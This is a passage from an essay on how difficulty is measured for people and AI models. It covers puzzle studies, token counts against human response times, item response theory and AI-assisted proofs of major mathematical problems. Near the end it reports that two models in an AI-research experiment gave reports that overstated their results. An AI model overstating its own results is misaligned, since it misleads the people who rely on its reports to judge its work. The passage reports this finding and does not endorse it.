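Random choice of tokens is another possible cause of errors. If a model gets each token right 99.99% of the time, its chance of writing 10,000 tokens without a mistake is only about 37%. Shojaee and colleagues reran DeepSeek-R1 with the randomness turned off. It failed at eight disks, although it had solved 18.2% of the eight-disk puzzles with randomness on. Random errors therefore cannot be the main explanation.

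Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that would print the solution for 15 disks. The models were usually right and used fewer than 5,000 tokens, while a list of all 32,767 moves would have taken about 330,000. Lawsen ran too few trials to establish a reliable success rate, and the program is so widely published that a model could have memorised it, as Shojaee and colleagues point out. Still, the test shows that a model can know a method even though it cannot write out every move.

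### Which measure of difficulty each side used

Shojaee and colleagues measured a puzzle's difficulty by the fewest moves needed to solve it. By this measure, the ten-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 1,023 moves, is 93 times as hard as the river crossing that takes 11. They counted an answer as correct only if it listed every move and none was illegal.

Shojaee and colleagues mainly measured how hard it is to carry out a solution, while Lawsen measured how hard it is to find one, based on the difficulty of working out each move. A simple rule gives the next move in the Tower of Hanoi, so by Lawsen's measure adding disks makes the task longer but hardly any harder, and a short program that solves the puzzle is a complete answer. Both measures are computational standards of difficulty.

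Shojaee and colleagues acknowledge that the number of moves does not predict which puzzle will be harder for a model, and they use it mainly to compare different sizes of the same puzzle. They suggest that models failed the river crossing because larger versions are rare on the web. This model-relative explanation resembles McCoy's finding about rare tasks.

Even within one type of puzzle, a solution with more moves can be easier to find. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues report that Gemini 2.5 Pro reliably solved river crossings with 100 pairs and a four-person boat. One pair can ferry the others across one pair at a time, which takes 197 trips (99 over and 98 back). The hardest cases for the model were four or five pairs with a three-person boat, where very few sequences of moves work. The number of moves is therefore a poor measure of difficulty for river crossings, and a better one would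 account for how tightly the rules restrict each choice.

The Apple study is good evidence that reasoning models of early 2025 made mistakes in long, exact procedures, even when they were given the method. It is weak evidence of a fundamental barrier to reasoning, because its results varied greatly between puzzles, a different model did well on the river crossing, and an AI model has since found the faster 3SUM algorithm.

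### When the model can run code

When a model answers a 15-disk Tower of Hanoi puzzle with a program, a computer makes the 32,767 moves. A model that can run the program itself can use the computer's basic operations as well as its own. It can count the r's in "strawberry" with one command that works on letters, and follow a route through thousands of towns without writing down each one.

*Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (Koplow, Galanti and Poggio, 2026) measured how much difference this makes. In its puzzle, a hidden formula consists of many clauses. A clause is true if its own switch is on and three particular bits out of twelve are all 1, and the formula outputs 1 if an odd number of clauses are true. The model receives some of the clauses and 32 input-output examples, and has to find the three bits in the next clause. A random guess is right one time in 220.

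To solve the puzzle, the model can work out which known clauses are true in each example, remove their effect on the output, and look for the three bits that explain what is left. With 255 known clauses, this takes 32 × 255 = 8,160 simple checks, which a computer can do almost instantly. The table shows how often two leading models from mid-2026 found the next clause.

| Known clauses | GPT-5.6 Sol without code | GPT-5.6 Sol with code | Claude Opus 4.8 without code | Claude Opus 4.8 with code |
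|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| 127 | 3 of 100 | 50 of 50 | 3 of 100 | 49 of 50 |
| 255 | 1 of 100 | 44 of 46 | 0 of 100 | 49 of 50 |

Four more attempts by GPT-5.6 Sol with code ended in server errors. Even if we count those as failures, it succeeded 88% of the time with 255 clauses, compared with 1% without code.

Koplow and colleagues call the number of clauses the puzzle's depth. But a solver can check the known clauses in any order, so the experiment is better evidence of how much exact work a model can do than of how long a chain of dependent steps it can follow.

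The improvement could have come from planning the solution as a program, or from having a chance to revise it. To check this, the researchers let two smaller models solve one step with code, left the successful program and its output in the text, and then stopped them from running any code on the next step. Accuracy was below 1%, and three chances to revise the answer did not help, so the improvement came from running the code.

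To explain why they excluded tools, Shojaee and colleagues compare their tests to an exam in which students must integrate by hand, because the teacher already knows the answer and wants to see whether the students understand the method. They also ask how a model that cannot reliably follow a series of steps could be expected to write complex code. The clause puzzle is evidence against this argument, because models wrote programs that almost always worked even though they almost always failed to do the steps themselves.

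Code helps most with tasks that have an exact rule, such as the clause puzzle, and much less with tasks such as writing a tactful letter.

Whether tools should count as part of the solver depends on the purpose of the test. An employer will normally let a model run code, and should test it that way. A safety researcher who wants to know how much a model can work out without leaving a record has to take away the code, and perhaps the written steps too. GPT-5.6 Sol can find the 256th clause under the employer's conditions but not under the safety researcher's.

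## Experiments comparing human and machine difficulty

Researchers can give people and machines the same questions and compare which ones are hard for each. Reasoning models make this comparison easier because the number of tokens a model writes before answering is a rough measure of its effort, as response time is for a person.

Andrea de Varda, Evelina Fedorenko and colleagues at MIT published the best-known comparison in PNAS in November 2025. They gave people and reasoning models seven types of problem, ranging from arithmetic to ARC puzzles. MIT News' *The cost of thinking* explains that they counted the models' tokens instead of timing them because processing time depends more on the hardware than on how much reasoning the model does. Problems that took people longer also took the models more tokens. Arithmetic took people the least time and the models the fewest tokens, and ARC puzzles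 took the most of both.

Hu and Wang (2026), in *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial*, give the correlations for one of the models, DeepSeek-R1. Within a type, the correlation between human time and token count averaged 0.57, so token count accounts for roughly a third of the variation in human time. Across types, the correlation was 0.97, but this compares only seven averages, one for each type. An earlier version of the paper, *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans*, described the same pattern in four types of reasoning.

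### Reasoning effort and question length

Hu and Wang repeated six of the seven types with two open models, GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B. Correlations within a type ranged from 0.24 to 0.91, and the correlation across types was about 0.89. Changing the models' reasoning-effort setting between low, medium and high hardly affected these figures, but this was a weak test because the setting made little difference to how much the models wrote. On sums, the token counts were almost identical at all three levels. Hu and Wang conclude that the setting only limits how much a model can write, and that training determines how it divides its effort between questions.

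Their breakdown of the sums is stronger evidence that token counts follow difficulty. They compared subtraction with addition, sums with and without carrying, three numbers with two, and two-digit numbers with one-digit numbers. In 47 of 48 comparisons, the models wrote more tokens for the version that takes people longer. Carrying clearly slowed people down when the sums were written in digits but not when they were written in words, and the larger model showed the same pattern. A model that simply wrote more for longer questions would be unlikely to match people in such detail.

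Training affects the correlation with human times more than the effort setting does. Hu and colleagues found that when developers train a smaller model to copy a reasoning model's text, the average correlation falls from 0.64 to 0.34, although the smaller model still writes long chains of reasoning.

Critics of the MIT study doubt that it shows anything about how models think. Vankov and colleagues pointed out that models write long reasoning even for "2 + 2" and suggested that they have merely learned to be wordy. Dujmović argued that two systems can behave alike without working alike. De Varda and colleagues replied that they were describing a regularity in behaviour, not a shared mechanism. Such a regularity is enough to measure difficulty if it also holds for new questions.

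Question length complicates these comparisons, because longer questions take people more time to read. Arthur (2026), in *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning*, tested 120 people on 160 very short stories with a gap in the middle. In one, Alec works at a renaissance fair, and at the end "they had to make it seem like part of the act". The reader chooses which event fills the gap: Alec jumped up in front of everyone, or Alec's phone rang during a performance. An item's length correlated with people's response time at 0.67. After adjusting for length, Arthur found correlations of 0.23 to 0.55 between response time and the token counts of seven reasoning models. Hu and Wang did not adjust for length, so some of the agreement they found may come from reading time.

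People and models also tended to fail on the same stories. People chose the right answer 82.5% of the time when DeepSeek-R1 did, but only 47.8% of the time when it didn't. Arthur infers that both found the same stories hard, but some of the official answers may instead be doubtful. With two options, a score below 50% means that most people disagreed with the official answer on at least some stories. If the answer key is wrong, people and models will both lose marks for choosing the better explanation.

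People and models show some agreement on which tasks are hard even when there is no official answer. Davidson (2025), in *AI Reasoning Effort Mirrors Human Decision Time on Content Moderation Tasks*, showed 1,854 American adults pairs of invented social media posts and asked which was more likely to break a platform's rules. When both posts used the same slur, or neither used one, people took 4.5 seconds longer, about 40% of the median decision time. OpenAI's o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 also wrote far more tokens for those pairs. However, token count predicted human time poorly for individual pairs, since people took only about one second longer on a pair for which a model used one standard deviation more tokens than average.

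### How agreement within types can reverse across types

*Investigating Human–AI Discrepancies via Multiple-Solution Problems*, published by Stanford researchers in September 2026, reports a puzzle experiment in which arithmetic was hardest for people and easiest for models. The difficulty comparison uses 104 people who each attempted all 100 puzzles, 20 from each of five families: arithmetic, mazes, placing rooks on a chessboard so that none attacks another, Minesweeper and sudoku. The paper's total of 521 participants also includes 417 people who did a separate set.

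Within a puzzle family, the correlation between human time and a model's token count averaged 0.59 for GPT-5.6 Sol, 0.62 for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 0.72 for Claude Opus 4.8. When the researchers pooled all 100 puzzles, the correlations were negative, ranging from −0.51 to −0.32.

A small invented example shows how both results can be true.

| Puzzle | Seconds for people | Tokens for a model |
|---|---|---|
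| Arithmetic 1 | 50 | 100 |
| Arithmetic 2 | 60 | 200 |
| Arithmetic 3 | 70 | 300 |
| Maze 1 | 20 | 400 |
| Maze 2 | 30 | 500 |
| Maze 3 | 40 | 600 |

Among the three arithmetic puzzles, every extra ten seconds for people goes with 100 extra tokens for the model, so the correlation is exactly 1. The same is true of the three mazes. But every arithmetic puzzle takes people longer than any maze and takes the model fewer tokens. This difference between the families outweighs the agreement within each, so the correlation across all six puzzles is −0.54, a reversal known as Simpson's paradox.

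Both correlations are correct. Human times can help a lot in ordering mazes by difficulty for an AI model, but they would mislead someone deciding whether to give the model a maze or an arithmetic puzzle.

The averages also hide large differences between families. For Gemini, the correlation was 0.86 on the rook puzzles but only 0.15 on arithmetic. These estimates are rough because each family had 20 puzzles. The 95% confidence interval for arithmetic runs from −0.37 to 0.52.

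Arithmetic was the easiest type of task for people in the MIT study and the hardest in the Stanford study, but the arithmetic tasks were very different. The MIT sums mostly required people to carry out a method they had learned at school. In the Stanford puzzles, they had to combine four numbers to make 24. For example, 2, 3, 4 and 6 can be combined as 6 × 4 × (3 − 2) or 2 × 6 + 3 × 4. Each calculation is easy, but people have to search for the right combination. Models found answers with few tokens, perhaps because the puzzle is popular and their training data included many solutions, although the experiment did not test that explanation.

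The mazes add to the contrast because only the Stanford study included them. Its models received every puzzle as an image and could not use tools, so they had to read the walls from a picture before looking for a path. A correlation across task types depends heavily on which types the researchers choose, and these two studies had only seven and five. The 0.97 and the negative figures are accurate for the types each study chose, but neither is a good estimate for tasks in general.

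### Giving up and carrying on

Time and tokens also depend on how long a solver keeps trying. Wang (2026), who is not Hu's co-author, reanalysed three of the seven problem types in the MIT data in *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, comparing successful and failed attempts at the same problem.

On ARC puzzles, people's successful attempts took about 27% longer than their failed attempts at the same puzzle, but models wrote more when they failed. The ratio of the length of successful attempts to failed ones was about half as large for models as for people. Even so, puzzles that took people longer also tended to take models more tokens, with correlations of 0.16 to 0.30.

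The human pattern probably arises because some people give up early. Wang's data include every change people made to the coloured grids. Among failed attempts, the median was 16 changes in the fastest quarter and 79 in the slowest, so some people stopped quickly while others worked hard and still failed. When models failed, their reasoning contained more words such as "wait" and "actually" than successful reasoning of the same length.

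The results were similar for questions about everyday cause and effect, but less clear for problems about relations between things. When Wang analysed people and models separately on the relational problems, successful attempts were longer than failed ones in both groups. A joint analysis still found a difference between the groups, but each model had made only five to eight mistakes. Wang also had only one answer from each model to each problem, and so compared different models on a problem rather than repeated attempts by one model.

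A short response time can mean either that a puzzle was easy or that the person gave up on it. If researchers include failed attempts in the average, the hardest puzzles may look easier than they are. The Stanford researchers avoided this by using only the times of correct answers, as METR does, but that method ignores people who found a puzzle too hard.

### Computer work that takes hours

XLANG Lab's *OSWORLD 2.0* (2026) extends the comparison to much longer tasks. Its 108 computer jobs include filing an expense claim using receipts, emails and bank records, and the median job takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours. The researchers counted a job as easy for people if it took less than 30 minutes and hard if it took more than two hours. They counted it as easy for AI agents if the average partial score of five models was above 70% and hard if it was below 30%.

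Of the jobs that were hard for people, 76.3% were also hard for agents, as were 57.4% of the jobs that were of medium difficulty for people. Of the jobs that were easy for people, 44.4% were hard for agents and only 11.1% were easy.

The figures for easy jobs are based on very few cases. The only whole numbers that fit all these percentages and add up to 108 are 38 hard jobs, 61 medium and nine easy. Of the nine easy jobs, four were hard for agents, four medium and one easy. These nine jobs show that agents can fail at short tasks, but not how often this happens in office work generally.

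How the jobs are classified also depends on the cut-offs, which the researchers call illustrative. Even the best agent, Claude Opus 4.8, had an average partial score of 54.8%, so few jobs could count as easy. A newer group of agents might score above 70% on many more jobs, even if the order of the jobs stayed the same.

One reason for the mismatch is that agents see the screen as a series of still images. In one task, a pop-up window on a booking site keeps moving. A person can follow and close it, but by the time an agent has decided where to click, the button has moved. METR's software tasks rarely involve this kind of timing, which may be why the time humans take predicts agents' success better on those tasks.

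The time people took was still a useful guide to how hard a job was for agents. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 completed 20–24% of jobs that took people less than 45 minutes, but none that took more than 163 minutes. Agents also took more steps on longer jobs. The share of runs with 301 to 450 steps rose from 18.9% on jobs that were easy for people to 42.9% on hard ones.

### Inferring difficulty from passes and failures

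An average score treats a failure by a weak model the same as a failure by a strong one. Item response theory, which psychologists developed for educational tests, takes the difference into account. It starts from a table of which solvers passed which tasks, and estimates an ability for each solver and a latent difficulty for each task. Liu, Gala and colleagues (2026), in *BRIDGE*, use a version in which the chance that a model passes a task is

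*P* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*θ* − *b*)))

Here *θ* is the model's ability, *b* is the task's difficulty, and *a* is the task's discrimination, or how sharply the chance of passing rises with ability. When *θ* equals *b*, the model has a 50% chance of passing. METR's curve has the same shape, but it uses the logarithm of human time in place of *b*.

Suppose three models have abilities of −1, 1 and 3, and only the strongest passes a task with a discrimination of 1. If the task's difficulty is 2, the weakest model has a 95% chance of failing, the middle one has a 73% chance of failing, and the strongest has a 73% chance of passing. The chance of all three results is 0.95 × 0.73 × 0.73 ≈ 0.51. If the difficulty were 0, the chance of the same results would be only 0.19. A difficulty of 2 fits the results much better, and the best estimate is about 2.1. In practice, nobody knows the models' abilities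 beforehand, so a program estimates the abilities, difficulties and discriminations together.

The method can't estimate a task's difficulty if all three models fail it. A difficulty of 5 explains three failures better than a difficulty of 2, a difficulty of 10 explains them better still, and so on without limit, so there is no best value. The task could be slightly too hard for the strongest model or far beyond it. If all three models pass, there is again no best value, because a lower difficulty always explains the results better.

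### Converting latent difficulty into human time

The numbers on this scale have no meaning by themselves, because adding 5 to every ability and every difficulty would leave all the predictions unchanged. Liu and colleagues linked the scale to human completion times by fitting a straight line between the latent difficulty of 170 METR tasks and the logarithm of their known human times. The line accounted for 81% of the variation. Each extra unit of difficulty multiplied the human time by about 2.26, so a task two units harder than a 30-minute task should take a person 30 × 2.26² ≈ 153 minutes.

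Liu and colleagues could then estimate human times for other tests using only AI models' passes and failures. They checked the method on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges for which the fastest human solution times are known, and 92.3% of the estimates were between half and twice the actual time. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 consistently overestimated the times when working from descriptions of the challenges. But the check left out the challenges that no model solved, so it does not cover the hardest ones.

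Converting latent difficulty into human time is least reliable where the time a task takes people doesn't track its difficulty for models. Nguyen and Fithian found that METR's tasks barely get harder for AI systems as human completion time rises from two to 30 minutes, so a small error in latent difficulty could become a large error in time in that range. Jobs like the four in *OSWORLD 2.0* that people found easy and agents found hard would cause a bigger problem. The method uses only the agents' failures, so it would probably estimate that such a job takes a person hours.

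Liu and colleagues also used their scale to estimate that the best models' time horizons doubled about every six months. This result is only partly independent of METR's trend, because the link between difficulty and time comes from METR's tasks, though they describe it as independent confirmation. They estimated a time horizon of roughly two hours for the best model. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5, which they rank above Gemini 3 Pro, was more than twice as long, though its wide confidence interval includes two hours.

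In 2025, the research group Epoch AI built a similar statistical model that estimates one difficulty for each benchmark rather than for each task. According to Liu and colleagues, Epoch AI connects its scale to human time by comparing AI models' estimated abilities with METR's time horizons. This approach needs only each AI model's overall score on each benchmark, but it cannot show which questions are hard. An AI model would score 50% both on a benchmark of middling questions and on one where half the questions were trivial and half were impossible.

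The two approaches gave similar growth rates, but Epoch AI ranked Gemini 3 Pro first, while Liu and colleagues ranked Claude Opus 4.5 above it. They suspect that the difference comes from the choice of benchmarks. If so, a model's measured ability on either scale depends partly on which tasks the researchers included.

### Does difficulty depend on which models take the test?

A common objection to these scales is that a task's difficulty depends on which models are tested. *DARE* (Lee, Jung and Nam, 2026) defines the difficulty of a software repair task as the share of coding agents that fail it. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, reported success rates rose from 33.2% in 2024 to 80.9% by early 2026, so the corresponding average failure rate fell from 0.67 to 0.19 on the same problems.

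The tasks' order of difficulty was much more stable. Lee and colleagues took 125 agents that had attempted all 500 problems, split them into two groups in several ways, and compared how the groups ranked the problems. The rank correlation was 0.92 between earlier and later agents and 0.89 between stronger and weaker ones. It was lower, at 0.81, between agents using OpenAI's models and agents using Anthropic's, partly because those groups had only 12 and nine agents. For this kind of work, the objection therefore applies to how hard a task is, but mostly not to which tasks are harder.

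Item response theory handles improving agents better than a failure rate does, because a stronger model gets a higher ability and the task's difficulty can stay the same. But the simple version described above assumes that all solvers find the tasks hard in roughly the same order. That assumption holds much better for a group of AI models than for a group that includes people. Across all 100 Stanford puzzles, the models' token counts correlated with each other at 0.76 to 0.88 but correlated negatively with human times. A scale based on those three models would rate most mazes as harder than most arithmetic puzzles, the reverse of the human order. Adding similar models would make the estimates more precise but would not bring the scale closer to the human order.

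### Problems with time, tokens and the choice of tasks

Response time and token count are different quantities, so researchers can compare only their relative values. A person's time includes reading the question and pressing a key. A model's token count leaves out the calculation inside each pass through the network, and it depends on the tokenizer and on how wordy training has made the model. For the same pairs of posts in Davidson's experiment, o3 wrote an average of 303 reasoning tokens, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote 898 and Grok 4 wrote 1,600. These averages don't show that the choice was five times as hard for Grok 4 as for o3.

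A model's reasoning tokens are not a reliable record of its thinking. De Varda told MIT News that the reasoning often contains errors or nonsense even when the final answer is correct. Token counts can still help rank questions by difficulty, just as the time someone spends on an exam question can be informative even if their rough notes make no sense.

Token counts also vary from one run to the next. Arthur ran GPT-OSS-20B 25 times on each story, with some randomness in how it chose tokens, and averaged the counts. This raised the correlation with human time from 0.41 to 0.55. So when an experiment runs each model only once, some of the disagreement between human and machine difficulty is probably measurement noise.

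The choice of tasks can change the result even more. The Stanford researchers used puzzles that both people and models could solve reliably. Wang left out the sums because the reasoning models made almost no mistakes on them, and Liu and colleagues left out the challenges that no model solved. Each choice was reasonable, but together they exclude many of the tasks that are easy for everyone or impossible for everyone. Narayanan complained that researchers seldom discuss such tasks.

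Suppose there are 20 tasks on which people and models each succeed either 40% or 60% of the time, with every combination equally common. The correlation between their success rates is zero. If we add 20 tasks that both always solve and 20 that neither ever solves, the correlation rises to 0.98, although people and models still disagree just as much about the original 20. Neither figure is more correct, because no one has a complete list of tasks from which to draw a fair sample.

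## How the choice of measure changes verdicts on AI

The table below compares six tasks. The step counts are for carrying out a known solution or checking a finished proof, not for finding one. Several entries are rough estimates.

| Task | Steps | Length of program or proof | Human time | Who can do it | AI in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiply two ten-digit numbers on paper | About 200 | A few lines | Ten minutes or so | Most people who went to school | Leading models almost never fail |
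| Move 20 disks in the Tower of Hanoi | 1,048,575 | 70 characters | Twelve days without sleep | Anyone with enough patience | Easy for a model that can run code |
| Outline the cats in a photograph | A billion or more | A neural network | About a minute | Almost everyone | Usually succeeds |
| Fold a basket of laundry | Unknown | A neural network | 20 minutes | Most adults | Works in some businesses, with human help |
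| Do a day's programming | Unknown | Varies | Eight hours | Trained programmers | Succeeds more often than not |
| Prove the Riemann hypothesis | About 10¹⁴ | 76,000 lines | Unsolved for 167 years | Nobody before November 2026 | Succeeded once, with a mathematician |

The cat task is the easiest by human time, and the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, is the hardest. If we count steps instead, multiplication is the easiest, and the cat task takes millions of times as many. The Tower of Hanoi takes a person much longer than a day's programming, but its program is the shortest in the table. For employers, the most important comparison is between laundry and programming. Programming takes a person 24 times as long as laundry, and far fewer people can do it, yet coding agents are well ahead of household robots.

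Program length gives the oddest ranking, in which outlining cats is harder than proving the Riemann hypothesis if we count only the proof's own code. The proof is written in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step of an argument. Its 76,000 lines, at 50 characters each, come to about 30 million bits, while an image network for outlining cats, with ten million parameters, takes up 160 million. But the proof builds on Mathlib, a public library of formal mathematics with about 2.5 million lines. Including the library adds about a billion bits and reverses the order, so the ranking depends on whether the reference machine comes with Mathlib installed.

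### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann Hypothesis is a claim about where the zeta function equals zero. Knowing this helps mathematicians estimate how often prime numbers occur, as Williams explains in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with an internal Claude model. People across the Lean community checked it with several independently written programs, and the next day the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

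Few tasks have been harder than proving the Riemann Hypothesis, if difficulty is judged by human failure. Mathematicians had tried for more than 160 years (Yates, 2026, *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*), and the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for a proof. Forecasters took that record seriously. According to Williams, the mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050. Superforecasters, people with unusually good records of prediction, gave a 10% chance that anyone would solve another of the institute's seven Millennium problems by the end of 2026. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the projected date on the forecasting site Metaculus was in the 2040s as recently as July and 2035 just before the announcement.

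Years of failure are still a crude measure of difficulty. Fermat's Last Theorem went unproved for 357 years, which by this measure would make it more than twice as hard as the Riemann Hypothesis. The count also includes years in which nobody had the necessary tools. After a very early look at the new proof, Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, wrote that it appeared to use the full power of modern work on arithmetic geometry and the Langlands program, which connects number theory with other parts of mathematics. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, reports a number theorist's view that the argument draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. If so, nobody could have found this proof in the first century of trying.

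Proof length is even less stable. Alpöge's release had 17.4 million lines. *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行* (Jay, 2026) reports that five days later, a team at Anthropic working with Claude published a version with 76,000. If length measured difficulty, the Riemann hypothesis would have become almost 230 times easier in those five days. The team also wrote a version for human readers, which is about four times as long as the compact one. Page counts have also been unreliable. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Alpöge first said a written version ran to more than 250,000 pages, then admitted that this was a joke and that the real figure was about 60,000.

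How long a proof has to be depends on what its readers already know. Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is 129 pages long. A complete proof in Lean took 13 million lines, which Claude wrote in 11 days, according to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026). Expert readers fill in familiar steps and trust earlier theorems, while Lean accepts only what has already been proved in Lean. Jay reports that the final argument took up 6.6% of Alpöge's original. The rest built the tools for it, including many established theories that were missing from Mathlib. Most of the 17.4 million lines therefore reflected gaps in Mathlib more than the difficulty of the new idea.

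Measured by Kolmogorov complexity, however, a proof of the Riemann hypothesis isn't complex. A program can go through all possible texts in order and stop at the first one that Lean accepts as a proof. This program needs far fewer than 76,000 lines, so the proof it would eventually print has a low *K*. The search would take longer than any computer could run, so the proof may still have enormous logical depth.

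The computing power used in the search should be the most direct measure of how hard a proof is to find, but little information about it is public. Grey Enlightenment's blog post *You couldn’t have proved the Riemann hypothesis on a $200/month Claude/GPT plan* (2026) notes that Alpöge has not disclosed how much of Anthropic's computing power he used. His timeline, as Mowshowitz summarises it, runs from a related OpenAI result on 6 October to the proof on 16 November. Those 41 days exclude the work behind OpenAI's result. They may also exclude earlier work, since Torres cites Quanta Magazine's account of months of repeated, expert-guided effort. Alpöge had picked out two ideas to combine and the right setting to try them in before, as he put it, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

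The cost of a successful search also means little without the cost of the failures. Suppose a company spends $1,000 on each of 1,000 open problems and solves 50 of them. Each successful attempt costs $1,000, but the company spends $20,000 per solved problem. In October, OpenAI published solutions to several hundred open problems (377 by Quanta's count and 706 by Williams's), and Quanta reported that most came from a single prompt. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Henry Wilton complains that OpenAI has not shared how it selected the problems or how often its attempts failed. Without that information, nobody outside the company can say how hard such problems are for its model.

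### A five-page counterexample

On 2 December, Anthropic published a solution to the invariant subspace problem. An operator is a rule, such as a rotation or a stretch, that moves every point of a space in a regular way. When a globe turns, its axis stays in place, so the axis is an invariant subspace. The problem concerns Hilbert spaces with infinitely many dimensions, where lengths and angles work much as they do in ordinary space. It asks whether every operator that stretches distances by at most some fixed factor has an invariant subspace other than the zero point and the whole space. An internal Claude model built an operator that has no such subspace, so the answer is no.

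The headline of Antipov's *5 страниц против столетия исследований* (2026) compares five pages with a century of research. These figures measure different things, the length of the answer and the time people spent looking for it. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026) counts 3,753 lines of Lean, about a twentieth the length of the compact Riemann proof. The auditors also rebuilt the proof, and it passed three separate checkers.

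The counterexample was short enough to write down and check by hand, so its length does not explain why people missed it. It could still have been hard to find. Five pages hold about 15,000 characters, and even if each character carries only one bit of information, there are 2¹⁵⁰⁰⁰, or about 10⁴⁵⁰⁰, possible texts of that length.

Part of the difficulty was not knowing which answer to look for. In the 1980s, Per Enflo and Charles Read built operators without invariant subspaces in Banach spaces, a wider class in which angles need not make sense. But for Hilbert spaces, Enflo and Charles Neville each posted a preprint in 2023 claiming that an invariant subspace always exists. The new result contradicts both preprints. If a mathematician spent ten years trying to prove the wrong answer, those years would be added to the record of failed attempts, but they would be very little evidence of how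 hard the right answer was to find.

### Was it easy all along?

When a machine succeeds at something people found hard, some people conclude that it was never hard. Writers call this the AI effect, and it is almost as old as the field. In 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum, who wrote the early chatbot ELIZA, observed that a program loses its magic once somebody explains how it works. Pamela McCorduck's history *Machines Who Think* (1979) describes critics who met each new success by denying that it involved thinking. That year, Douglas Hofstadter predicted in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* that only a generally intelligent program could beat any player at chess. In 1996, after Deep Blue had won a game against Garry Kasparov, Hofstadter told The New York Times that he used to think chess required thought and now realised that it didn't.

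Newman suggests that people react this way because the machine uses a different method. An aeroplane is faster than Usain Bolt, but nobody would say that it is "really running".

Mathematicians have begun to make the same comparison. *After Math* (De Toffoli and Duede, 2026) reports that Tristan Buckmaster, who worked on the Navier–Stokes problem in fluid flow, called OpenAI's solution of it in September a "Deep Blue–Kasparov moment". In the Proofs and Prompts collection, Xiaolei Wu recalls that, a month later, some people said the problems OpenAI had solved in their own fields weren't so important. Wu disagreed, having found almost all the major open problems of group theory on the list of solved problems.

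Whether a problem was "easy all along" depends on what "easy" means. If it means easy for people, the forecasts are good evidence against the claim, because forecasters made them before they could know the result. The Riemann hypothesis was as hard for an unaided mathematician on 21 November as it had been a week earlier. If "easy" means that a short answer existed, the claim is partly true of the invariant subspace problem, though nobody could have known that beforehand.

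A more defensible claim is that success at chess was poor evidence of general intelligence. Hofstadter was right to change his mind about this, since Deep Blue could do nothing but play chess. His original prediction was wrong, but he could correct it without saying that chess was easy.

The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argues, in a post that Mowshowitz quotes, that the Riemann hypothesis differs from earlier results because it was the challenge people had most often named in advance as a warning sign. He says people could reasonably ask of the earlier results whether AI was solving famous problems that happened to be easier for it. This is a good reply to the charge that the problem was chosen after seeing which ones AI had solved. But naming one problem in advance cannot show how far the success extends beyond mathematics, where a program can check every answer. Yudkowsky expects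 the methods to carry over to "anything you can definitely test", which includes improving AI. Williams considers it possible that AI can solve the hardest mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding.

Some mathematicians now want to reward explanation as well as proof. *If math is more than proof* (Sanderson, 2026) describes a widespread view that proofs were always a stand-in for human understanding, and proposes giving academic credit for explanations that make clear where an idea comes from. This adds a standard of success without requiring anyone to deny that proving the theorem was hard, though critics might see it as another case of moving the goalposts. The Riemann proof did not meet this standard at first. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) is a 265-page working guide, written with three AI systems, that derives the result from thirteen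 hypotheses without fully proving any of them.

### From the hardest tasks to easier ones

An AI model that can do tasks people find hard can't necessarily do the ones they find easier. It is natural to expect otherwise, because a person who proved a famous theorem could almost certainly plan a holiday too. People with one strong ability tend to have others, and nearly everyone learns the same everyday skills while growing up.

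Suppose a model has an ability of 7 in formal science and 2 in understanding other people on the demand scales described earlier. The simple formula based on the gap between ability and demand gives it a 73% chance of solving a mathematical problem at level 6, but only a 12% chance of correctly answering a question about people at level 4. Far more people can answer the question about people, but the model's mathematical ability doesn't help with it.

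Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026) describes an experiment in which AI models tried to invent a better way of training models. Human researchers had recently found such a method, which two of the models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's improvement and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models' reports overstated the results. Two newer models came closer but did not fully match the human method, even though they already had information about it.

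Measured in human years, inventing the training method was far easier than proving the Riemann hypothesis. It was harder for the models, probably in part because they lacked quick, reliable feedback. Narayanan sees this lack as a limit on AI reasoning in general. A training experiment costs money, takes time and may give a misleading result, and nothing like Lean exists to reject an exaggerated report. One weakness of the comparison is that GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 are public models, while Alpöge used an internal one that may be stronger.

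The standard of success also affects how bad the result looks. Both models failed if they had to match the human method, but GPT-5.6 Sol did something useful if any real improvement counts. A company that could cheaply run the search many times might be satisfied with 15%.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) tried a standard closer to ordinary academic life. They gave agents two research questions whose answers human researchers had found but not yet published. The agents handled all the engineering, which most engineers would find hard, but those researchers rejected both results.

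### HAWK: bits and human review

Cryptographers depend on both computational and human standards of difficulty. They state a scheme's strength in bits, where *k* bits means the best known attack takes about 2^*k* operations. They trust this number because specialists have long searched for a better attack and not found one.

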